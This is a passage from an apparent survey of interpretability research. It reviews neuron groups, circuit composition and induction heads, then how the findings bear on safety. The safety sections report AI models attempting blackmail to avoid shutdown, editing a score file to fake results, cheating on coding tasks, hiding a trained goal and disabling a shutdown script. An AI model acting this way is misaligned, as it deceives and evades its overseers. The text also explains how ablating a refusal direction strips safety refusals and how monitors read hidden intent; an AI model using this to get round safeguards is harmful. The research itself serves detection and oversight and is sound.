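After "an", the next word should start with a vowel sound. A group of six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, promotes such words. After "Diagnostic services play an", Llama normally predicts "essential" with a probability of 75%, but without these neurons its top prediction is "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested the group of six neurons on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", not just those that had already passed. Most predictions barely changed when they kept only these six neurons and the four that are always important, out of 86,016 in the six layers. The prompts for which the model could predict the right word without the group were mostly familiar phrases, such as "to give you an example".

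The researchers tested every combination of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers switched off. The average divergence from the normal prediction was about 0.06 with all six on and 4.56 with all six off. Switching off any one of them made almost no difference. This was true even of the strongest, in layer 14, which reduced the divergence to 0.68 when it was the only one on. Switching off that neuron and one other raised the divergence to 0.65, and switching off a third raised it to 2.20.

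Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. It is an extreme case of individual effects not adding up to the group's effect. Removing the whole group has an enormous effect, but each neuron's effect is close to zero, so a researcher who ablated neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

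### Coverage and what it counts

At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained", meaning that a group accounts for what the MLPs in at least one layer contribute to the prediction at the last token. The model has 32 layers, and all its attention heads and the neurons at earlier tokens keep working during the tests. In the example above, the six neurons explain why the next word starts with a vowel, but not why it should be "essential" instead of "effective".

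Coverage falls as the requirement gets stricter:

| Requirement | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| One group explains at least 1 layer | 10.3% |
| One group explains at least 4 layers | 8.7% |
| One group explains at least 12 layers | 3.3% |
| At least 1 layer, with at most 16 neurons in the group | 6.7% |
| At least 8 layers, with at most 16 neurons in the group | 2.5% |

The researchers tried thousands of groups with many combinations of layers, so some could pass by luck. To measure this, they shuffled the neurons between groups within each layer and reran the tests. This comparison used about a tenth as many prompts to find the groups. The real groups covered 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%, so roughly three of the ten percentage points don't depend on having identified the right groups. One likely reason is that a single powerful neuron can be enough to explain a layer, whichever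 neurons it is grouped with. The shuffled result applies only to the one-layer requirement, so it doesn't show that the 3.3% for twelve layers is no better than chance. A random group should be much less likely to explain twelve layers at once.

Shilov and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sort 5,281 groups by function. The groups all came from one level of detail, and each explained at least ten of the new prompts.

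| Function | Share of groups | Share of the prompts these groups explain |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing particular tokens | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |

Common phrases, such as "each other", accounted for more than ten times as many prompts as retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, recalling facts and copying names from the text. Groups at this level of detail covered 5.7% of all prompts, so those for retrieval and computation covered at most 0.17%, even though a quarter of the main data was mathematical. The classification may contain errors, but only very large ones would reverse this result.

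The method favours frequent behaviours that depend on a few neurons at one position. Retrieval and computation often depend on attention heads and on processing at earlier tokens, which the method can't detect. The researchers therefore warn that small groups of neurons could explain more than 10.3%. People may still understand less than 10.3% of the model, because the groups account for only part of each prediction and most are described only by a label.

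### What would count as high leverage

A mechanism has high leverage over loss if removing it, along with anything that can replace it, eliminates a large part of the model's improvement over a simple baseline such as n-gram counts. Copying from earlier text comes closest to this. In the experiment by Şahin and colleagues, the model trained to avoid copying had a loss 1.09 nats higher than the ordinary model's, roughly a hundred times the direct effect of L10H7. That gap overstates the value of copying, but a tenth of it would still be large. Copying involves many heads, however, so no single component has this much leverage.

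If a mechanism explains a high share of one component's effect, that suggests it describes the component well. To estimate how much of the model's behaviour the mechanism explains, we need to multiply that share by the component's contribution to the behaviour. The share should also be well above what the same test gives for components that do something else, and the 76.9% for copy suppression only partly meets that standard.

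To judge how much of a model's behaviour a mechanism explains, researchers need to test whether its parts remain faithful on tasks that weren't used to find them. Faithfulness on a single task, however high, doesn't show this. The 28 addition neurons do well on this test because they also support questions about months and hours, although only within one layer's MLP.

High leverage in coverage would mean that a few dozen groups explained many layers of most predictions. Goodfire's results show some concentration. The ten broadest groups covered about 1.5% of prompts, around a quarter of what all the groups at the same level of detail covered. The other three quarters took thousands of groups, many of which complete a single phrase. Explaining these ten groups would be a good start on English grammar and formatting, but each of the many remaining mechanisms would explain very little.

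## Whether new tasks can be explained by combining known mechanisms

Each of Goodfire's neuron groups explains a narrow range of behaviour. A short list of mechanisms could still explain a lot if researchers could combine them, because even a few mechanisms have many possible combinations. Someone who understood copying, binding and addition might then work out how a model does a new task without tracing its circuit from scratch.

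### What a successful explanation has to do

To show that known mechanisms explain a new task, researchers would need to do three things:

1. Name the parts in advance, and identify each one in the model with a test that doesn't involve the new task.
2. Predict which parts the new task's circuit will contain and how they will connect.
3. Predict what interventions will do, including which wrong answers the model will give.

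Suppose a prompt says that Ann was born in August and Bob in March, then asks which month comes six months after Ann's. Earlier findings suggest that binding retrieves "August", the shared addition neurons calculate 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers convert 14 into "February". If so, swapping the tags that bind months to people should change the answer to "September". Removing the addition neurons should make the answer less accurate, but the model should still be able to say when Ann was born.

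Researchers more often find a circuit first and then give its parts familiar names. This is weaker evidence that known mechanisms explain the task, because labels such as "moves information" or "promotes the answer" fit some part of almost any circuit, and researchers can choose labels to suit a circuit they have already seen. Merullo and colleagues provided stronger evidence on the Colored Objects task by using the IOI circuit to predict how the mover heads would respond to an intervention.

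### Merging circuits for string operations

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested whether circuits for simple operations can combine to perform others. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols using ten operations. Four of these join two strings or discard one of them. The other six change a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
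|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

To find the circuit for an operation, they assigned a learned number s_i to each activation in the attention and feed-forward blocks, then minimised:

mismatch with the full model + λ · Σ_i σ(β · s_i)

The sigmoid σ gives each activation a mask value, which moves towards 0 or 1 as β increases during training. A value of 1 keeps the activation, and a value of 0 replaces it with its average. The constant λ controls how strongly the method favours small circuits. Mondorf and colleagues also tested the method on small transformers compiled from known programs, and it recovered every neuron in the correct circuits.

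The circuits for the ten operations kept between 13% and 39% of the activations. Most pairs of circuits had an intersection over union between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with about 0.09 for two random sets that each contain 16% of the model. But overlap was a poor predictor of whether one circuit could do another's task. The circuits for reverse and swap had an overlap of 0.42, the highest among the six operations in the table, yet the reverse circuit got only 1% of swap problems right.

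The repeat circuit solved 90% of copy problems, but the copy circuit solved no repeat problems. This is compatible with the repeat circuit reusing the copying mechanism, since a circuit with only the parts needed for copying may be unable to start the string again.

Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. The table shows accuracy on each operation.

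| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% | 21% | 1% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Repeat and reverse merged | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Swap | 65% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% | 7% |
| Swap and reverse merged | 57% | 2% | 0% | 45% | 60% | 33% |

Merging the repeat and reverse circuits produced a circuit that can usually echo, which neither could do alone, but the merged circuit lost most of the ability to reverse.

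These results show that merged circuits can perform new tasks, but they are weak evidence that the model builds echo from repeat and reverse. Applying the two operations in sequence would give D C B A D C B A, which isn't an echo. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that merging moves the activations towards a task that the full model can already do, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing the result.

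The full model had also learned to echo during training. A merged circuit contains more of that model than either original circuit, so it might regain some abilities just because it is larger. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit would help test this. To show that the parts combine predictably, researchers would also have to predict which operation each merger will produce before testing it.

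### Induction heads and the map of a graph

*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) described an ability that seemed to need a new mechanism. The researchers placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk, a sequence in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. The prompt contained only this sequence. After about a thousand words, the model put roughly 90% of its probability on neighbours of the current word. When they averaged the activations for each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions, the words formed a grid.

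Park and colleagues concluded that the model had reorganised its representations to match the graph, and that this allowed it to do the task. Arditi (2026) proposed a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Every word that has followed "apple" in the walk must be a neighbour of "apple", so an induction circuit that copies the word that followed "apple" last time will always give a valid answer, without representing the grid.

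Arditi identified the relevant heads with the standard test on repeated random tokens rather than by how well they performed on the grid. He then set their outputs to zero.

| Heads removed | Probability on valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
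| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Previous-token heads could also explain the grid in the plot. These heads add information about the previous word, which on a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the vector for word i then becomes roughly:

new vector_i = e_i + average of e_j over the neighbours j of i

Here e_i is the word's original vector. If the original vectors are perpendicular and equally long, a corner word and an adjacent word have a cosine similarity of 0 before mixing and 0.59 after. The corner word's similarity to its diagonal neighbour rises from 0 to 0.18, and its similarity to the opposite corner stays at 0. When Arditi applied this step to 16 random vectors, the same kind of plot showed a clear grid. In Llama, removing 32 previous-token heads disrupted the grid, but removing 32 induction heads did not.

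This is the best example so far of a known mechanism explaining a seemingly new ability, although the explanation came after Park and colleagues had described the behaviour. The explanation is also incomplete. Arditi points out that previous-token heads work from the start of the text, so neighbour mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words.

Two replies argue that the grid does matter for the task. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed three directions that contained most of the grid structure, which lowered the probability on valid words from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions had no noticeable effect. Removing only the top 32 copy heads lowered the probability to 28%, and removing both the heads and the grid directions lowered it to 20%, close to the chance level of 18.8%.

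Ransome concluded that the grid is part of how the heads contribute to the answer. But the directions he removed also distinguish the 16 words from each other, so removing them could make it harder for an induction head to recognise the current word. A better control would remove other directions that distinguish these words but contain less of the grid structure.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama uses both induction and a representation of the whole graph. They gave Llama walks on a grid and on a ring, then patched the final word's activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. Patching in late layers made grid neighbours more probable, even when those pairs of words had never appeared together in the ring prompt.

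However, the grid prompt could have contained those pairs. The model's induction heads could then have found the right neighbours before the researchers copied the activations, so the result doesn't show that the model had inferred the graph. A clearer test would use a pair that the model has seen in only one order. If "apple" has often preceded "bird" but never followed it, a model using only ordinary induction would have no basis for predicting "apple" after "bird", but one that had inferred the graph could predict it.

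### Adding reasoning steps together

*AlgoTrace* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2025) looked for reusable parts in longer reasoning, which it calls algorithmic primitives. These are minimal operations such as finding the nearest city or calculating a distance. The study examined Microsoft's Phi-4 as it wrote out solutions to problems, including the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

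The researchers sorted the model's activations at one layer into 50 clusters and labelled each cluster using the text where it occurred. For each cluster, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads over its tokens to get a vector, much as other researchers had made function vectors. They then added the vector to the residual stream and checked whether the model performed the corresponding operation more.

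| Vector added | Share of routes that go to the nearest city | Number of different routes | Words about checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | +56.1% | +72.0% | +104.3% |
| Generate a path | +4.8% | +143.9% | +25.0% |
| Compute a distance | +22.2% | +36.5% | +198.9% |
| Compare and verify | +29.5% | +48.4% | +706.5% |

Each behaviour increased most with a relevant vector, but most vectors also considerably affected the other behaviours. Each figure is the largest increase across six layers and several strengths, so the figures overstate the effect of a typical intervention.

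A test on simpler tasks comes closer to testing a prediction about how parts combine. It used two vectors, one from prompts that asked for the last node of a path and one from prompts that asked which node had the higher reward. The combined task asked which of the paths' last nodes had the highest reward. For example, if the paths are A–B–C and D–E–F, and the rewards are 90 for B, 40 for C and 75 for F, the answer is F. With both vectors added and no examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B did the combined task almost as well as it normally did with examples.

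Lippl and colleagues found that this worked in some other models but not all, and suggested that models may combine operations in different ways. Even where it works, adding a vector shows only that the model can respond to the two signals together, not that it uses the same signals when it learns the task from examples. Removing each vector's direction while the model learns from examples would test this. If the model does use these signals, then removing the one for the end of a path, for instance, should make it tend to answer B.

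Some vectors taken from short prompts also worked in a very different setting, while Phi-4 was solving a travelling salesperson problem. Adding the vector for "first node" or "last node" just after the model had written a route made it mention the corresponding city significantly more often, but not the city at the other end of the route.

### Recalling a state and then its capital

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to identify the state as Texas and its capital as Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced these two steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku using an attribution graph. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the model's MLP neurons, without a separate network to supply features.

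Their method selected 257 neurons that contributed to the answer. From these, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories in Anthropic's graph, which the researchers found striking because that graph came from a different model. But they already knew those categories when they picked the neurons, so some of the match may come from the selection. A later method from the same team, *ADAG* (2026), reduces this problem by grouping and describing the parts automatically.

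The steering experiments are better evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of each group by a constant between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if the second step uses whichever state the first step provides. Steering could change the model's top answer for every one of the six groups except "state". That group may matter less than its label suggests, or other neurons may have the same effect.

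They also steered a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this type. On most of them, steering could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". So the model can produce the result of the first step when the second step fails, which supports the idea that the two steps are partly separate.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tested the same idea in Gemma 2 on all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states. For each pair, the researchers suppressed features associated with one state and strengthened those associated with the other, which produced the intended capital in 72.8% of cases. However, they could steer the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination, and they switched combinations when another worked better. Strengthening the features for "Sacramento" can make the model say "Sacramento"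 even if it never uses "California" as an intermediate step. The success rate for steering only the state features would be a better measure of whether the steps combine.

A more direct test of reuse would be to patch the state's representation from "The capital of Texas is" into the longer question. If the model uses the same second step in both prompts, it should answer "Austin" whichever city the longer question mentions. Patching the same representation into a question about the state's governor should make the model name the governor of Texas.

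### The same heads under different instructions

Explaining tasks by combining parts is much harder if the parts do different things in different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, studied this by keeping the facts in a prompt the same and changing only the question. They told the model which of three connections exist (A to B, B to C, and A to C) and asked either whether the path from A to B to C is complete or whether A connects directly to C.

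The researchers chose three attention heads and one later point in the residual stream in each of five models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They pushed each head's output a fixed distance δ in both directions and measured the response at the later locations:

influence of i on j = (response of j to +δ − response of j to −δ) / 2δ

In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the influence of the first head on the third rose from 0.011 for the path question to 0.024 for the direct connection. Its influence on the later point in the residual stream fell from 0.045 to 0.035.

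Mohapatra and Bassett also report that, in four models, the pattern of influence changed more between questions than the pattern of importance for the answer. This comparison provides little evidence about heads, because the point in the residual stream accounted for at least 97.8% of the importance pattern. When they compared only the three heads, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two.

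Their strongest results come from prompts that ask the model to read either fact 1 or fact 2. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, they estimated the average difference between the two instructions in an early layer. Adding or subtracting this difference made each model answer the other question, even though the written instruction stayed the same. This switched the answer in all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers, while random changes switched none.

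The researchers then measured how much altering a fact changed each head's output. With the instruction to read fact 1 still in the prompt, the edit increased fact 2's share of the third head's response by 97.1 percentage points in Gemma and 91.8 in Qwen. The heads' influence on later parts also moved most of the way towards the pattern for the other instruction.

The heads may still be doing the same job as before. A head that always fetches the fact named in the instruction would respond to fact 1 in one case and fact 2 in the other. The early edit covers the part of the prompt that says which fact to read, so it may work like changing the number in the instruction. Individual heads also had little effect on the answer. Restoring the second or third head to its original output reversed less than 2% of the edit's effect.

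The researchers tested connections between heads more directly with a prediction test. For each prompt, they estimated how changes in the second head affect the third, with and without the edit. They then changed a fact at the second head and used these estimates to predict the third head's response. Using the estimate that matched the current condition, instead of the average of the two, reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. A fixed description of this connection would therefore be much less accurate in Gemma but only slightly less accurate in Qwen.

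In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned both models on graph tasks and asked them whether two connections were both present. They made the same change to the second head whether or not the fact it represented could affect the answer. In Gemma, the third head's average squared response was 1.40 times as large when the fact mattered as when it didn't. In Qwen, it was 1.53 times as large. Because the change was the same in both cases, this is better evidence that context changes how one part affects another.

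A catalogue that only lists which facts each head responds to would fail on these prompts. A useful entry would give a rule, such as "fetch the fact that matches the number in the instruction", and the conditions under which later parts use the result. Mohapatra and Bassett estimated each connection from the same prompt they made the prediction on, so they have not shown that such a rule carries over to new prompts. They suggest testing the estimates on new graphs and instructions without adjusting them for each prompt.

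## Which kind of target has helped with safety questions

Predicting behaviour from known parts matters most for safety, because a model may have harmful behaviours that nobody has seen yet. Here, safety-relevant understanding means knowledge that lets someone predict, detect or correct harmful or deceptive behaviour. Understanding most of the mechanisms in the previous sections doesn't meet this standard. For example, knowing how an induction head copies "waxwing" doesn't help anyone detect deceptive behaviour.

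### Attention sinks and repeated words

Some language models switch to unrelated text when a prompt makes them repeat one word many times. Researchers have found passages from the training data in that text, so the failure is also a privacy problem. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the failure to attention sinks.

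In Llama 2, heads in the first layer attend mainly to tokens other than the current one. This marks the first token, which has no other token to attend to, and a neuron in a later layer then makes it an attention sink. A long run of identical tokens disrupts the marking. Suppose k other tokens come before n copies of a token, and a head spreads its attention evenly. The other tokens receive a share of k / (k + n), which approaches zero as n grows. The rest of the output is an average of identical vectors, which equals the head's output for that token alone. The heads therefore mark the repeated tokens as if each came first, and these tokens become sinks too.

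To correct this, Yona and colleagues recorded the neuron's activation at the second token, where no sink should form, and used that value at every later position. In their examples, the patched model went back to repeating the word. Across three models and five benchmarks, scores changed by −1.83 to +0.97 points. The researchers call these changes negligible, but Mistral 7B got worse on all five benchmarks, by 0.48 to 1.11 points, so the patch may slightly reduce performance.

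The explanation also correctly predicted that other inputs that activate the sink neuron would cause the same failure. The researchers found some that don't repeat a word, which a filter that only looks for repetition would miss. However, they didn't measure how often the patch works, and they don't know how sinks lead a model to reproduce its training data. Some repeated words create no sinks, and the first layer works differently in the other models they studied.

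This is the clearest case of a known general mechanism explaining a safety problem. Other researchers had reported in 2023 that models can fail to repeat a word, and work on attention sinks had started for unrelated reasons, such as keeping long texts fluent. Without the work on attention sinks, it would have been much harder to guess that this failure involved the first token.

### Reading the J-space

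A newer result from Anthropic concerns a general mechanism with more direct uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens often gives nonsense in earlier layers, where vectors aren't yet in their final form. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change to the vector would affect the final layer, at the current token and at later ones. The researchers averaged these effects over a thousand prompts:

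J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t for all t′ ≥ t

readout = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The readout ranks words by how much the vector inclines the model to write them at some point, even if the model never writes them. Each word has its own direction in the residual stream, and the J-space consists of combinations of a few of these directions.

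Many parts of the model use the same J-space representation. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space. This single edit changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Deleting the J-space's most active contents left the model fluent and about as good as before at finding facts in a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero.

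The researchers also found attention heads that copy J-space directions between tokens. Removing the top 1% of them changed the model's most probable next token at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But it also cut the model's success rate at reporting a concept the researchers had inserted into the J-space from 54% to 9%. A ranking by average effect on ordinary text could easily have missed these heads.

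For safety, the main use so far has been to look for reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for about 30 words that suggest an artificial test, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

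So the original result had made the model look safer than it was. But in most of the altered runs, the model still refused to blackmail and gave ethical reasons. The researchers compared the altered model with the intact one. Damage to the J-space also impairs reasoning, so also testing the model with an equally prominent set of unrelated words removed would help to show that the blackmail came specifically from losing test awareness.

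Other examples come from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. The edit was already visible in the transcript, so the lens only added evidence about intent. In another, the lens showed "panic" and "fake" as the model moved towards inventing a software bug, before the model had written anything that suggested deception. A monitor could use such a signal as an early warning if it is rare in honest work.

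The researchers then tested a model whose training had made it cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space at the start of a response, but hardly ever in a normal model's. The signal was also strong in an earlier version that had trained on documents about cheating but had not yet had reinforcement learning on coding tasks, so some of it may reflect what the model had read rather than what it was about to do. The signal disappeared on prompts that didn't involve code, so an auditor who tested only ordinary conversation would have missed it.

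The J-space may also offer a way to correct behaviour. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only to give reflections that drew on a set of ethical principles. Its behaviour then improved on uninterrupted tasks. Removing the ethical concepts from the J-space largely reversed the improvement, which is good evidence that those concepts caused it.

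The lens works only for concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The researchers also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, as fluent writing does. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### The refusal direction

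Studies that begin with one behaviour have also produced useful results, often without tracing a circuit. The best-known example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They averaged a model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a vector r. To ablate this direction, they changed every residual stream vector x as follows:

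x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. On 100 harmful instructions, chat models normally refused nearly every time, but ablation effectively disabled refusal. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. The researchers concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

This knowledge lets someone predict and change an important behaviour. It also exposed a weakness in safety training, because anyone who can edit a model's activations can use the same method to remove its refusals. But it didn't explain how the model detects a harmful request, or which components then produce a refusal.

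Later work separated these two steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at a later token. Adding either one can make a model refuse a harmless request, but in Qwen2 and Llama 2 the harmfulness direction caused refusals much less often. The researchers also designed a prompt on which the two directions had opposite effects, so they can't be two measurements of the same thing. According to *Minionese* (2026), which summarises research on refusal, a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

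Harmfulness is a better signal for a monitor than refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only 0.16, so removing the refusal direction from the harmfulness vector would leave √(1 − 0.16²), or 98.7%, of its length.

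Refusal also turned out to have more than one direction. *Minionese* cites work by Tom Wollschläger and colleagues, who in 2025 found families of directions that can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because the request was unclear. Steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more of the harmful requests and refusing more of the harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of shared features, with other features affecting how the model phrases the refusal. The single direction was a useful approximation partly because many kinds of refusal overlap.

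### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs help explain how a model reaches its decision on a particular prompt, which the refusal direction does not. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku used them on several safety questions.

In the graphs for refusal, features for specific kinds of harmful content fed into a general "harmful request" feature. The general feature is active mainly in conversations between a user and an assistant, so the researchers think the model formed it during fine-tuning from concepts it already had. In a successful jailbreak, they found separate circuits promoting compliance and refusal at the same time.

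Another graph showed that the model's written reasoning could be false. When a user suggested an answer to a math problem, the model worked backwards to an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. For example, if the last step multiplies by 5 and the user expects 4, the intermediate value has to be 0.8. Someone who reads only the written solution can't tell that the model started from the user's answer.

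The most detailed case involved a model with a hidden goal. The researchers' colleagues had trained a chatbot to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One feature represented these biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one of the same prompts without the conversation format. The researchers then inhibited this and related features.

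| Behaviour | Normal | Features inhibited |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to add an unrequested rhyme after a poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling the user to call the emergency services, after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Encouraging the user to vote, after the same question | 56% | 0% |

The graph also showed where this explanation was incomplete. The model had learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, but most of the support for "chocolate" came from ordinary cooking features rather than the hidden-goal features. A developer who removed only the goal features could leave some of the trained behaviours in place.

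The researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were selected successes. They also warned that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computations, so a graph that shows no deception is weak evidence that a model is honest.

The later Jacobian lens study examined a model with the same kind of hidden goal, which allows a rough comparison. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in that model's J-space even on neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in the comparison model's. Neither word appeared with the logit lens. The Jacobian lens required only average effects over a thousand prompts, while the attribution graphs required a helper network with ten million features. Detecting the goal therefore took less computation with the Jacobian lens, but the graphs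 better explained how the goal affected particular answers. In both studies, the researchers already knew what the goal was, which makes detection much easier.

### The dispute over strategy

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had largely given up on fully reverse-engineering models, and gave its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now prefers to start with a safety problem and choose a proxy task, a test on current models where success would show real progress on that problem. It doesn't consider models such as GPT-2 Small a good default setting for research, because findings from them may not apply to advanced systems. Much of the research on copy suppression and IOI used such models.

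The team's main evidence is its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct a model's activations more accurately, but couldn't say what a better score was useful for. It learned more from trying practical tasks. For instance, it had expected classifiers built from interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

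Its leading example of success is an earlier attempt to deal with Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. Anthropic's standard alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but the rate of such behaviour rose to about 8% after researchers subtracted a vector for test awareness. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering. In another case, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, and didn't need to examine the model's internals. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and it always complied once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority.

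These cases support the view that probes and steering are often enough without circuits. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the Sonnet case to argue for his team's approach. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field probably dead. The team's written position is less absolute. The team recommends starting with prompting, steering and probing, and using more complex methods once these have failed. It also accepts that part of the field should continue curiosity-driven research, though team members disagree about how much.

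Leo Gao makes the basic-science argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), writing for himself and not for OpenAI's interpretability team. He compares behavioural experiments to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and interpretability to using a debugger, which shows the whole state of the program and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Seeing the whole state would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model is either well-behaved or only pretending to be. Gao also argues that future systems will differ from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

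As evidence of progress, Gao cites a new kind of model with very few connections, in which his team can explain behaviours about as complex as IOI with around half a dozen attention channels and neurons. But they trained these models from scratch to be easy to interpret, so the result doesn't yet show that existing models can be explained this way. Gao also concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts, gives a more general reason for optimism. Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand.

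In a reply to Gao, one commenter argued that no person could keep track of all the detail needed to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in a model. The commenter had once hoped that good approximate explanations would be enough, but self-repair and negative heads had made them less optimistic. Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that developers who use an interpretability signal to decide which models to keep will favour models that hide the signal. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade, though nobody has shown this.

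*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also objects to how the pragmatic approach measures success. It argues that interpretability methods have extra overhead yet must compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so the research that survives is whatever does best on the metric, even if it explains little. The warning is fair, but the DeepMind team's proxy tasks can include tests of understanding, such as finding a hidden goal without knowing it in advance.

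The evidence partly supports both sides. The repeated-word study depended on knowledge of attention sinks that a two-week project on that failure probably wouldn't have produced. But steering Sonnet 4.5 solved an urgent problem with little knowledge of mechanisms, and no study of general mechanisms has affected a safety evaluation as immediately. The J-space is a general mechanism that researchers quickly applied to concrete problems, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side.

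### Side effects of an intervention

Removing the cause of a harmful behaviour without damaging anything else is difficult when the targets are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, because ablating one task's circuit often harms other tasks nearly as much. Li and Subramani argue that this casts doubt on model editing and safety interventions that assume a behaviour has its own separate parts. Targeting neurons is more specific, but removing only those that recur across examples might leave many instances of a harmful behaviour intact.

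Interventions on directions are less exposed to this problem, because a head keeps working and loses only one part of what it reads or writes. Removing a direction doesn't change vectors at right angles to it. A vector whose cosine similarity with the direction is c loses a share c² of its squared length, which is 1% for c = 0.1 and 25% for c = 0.5.

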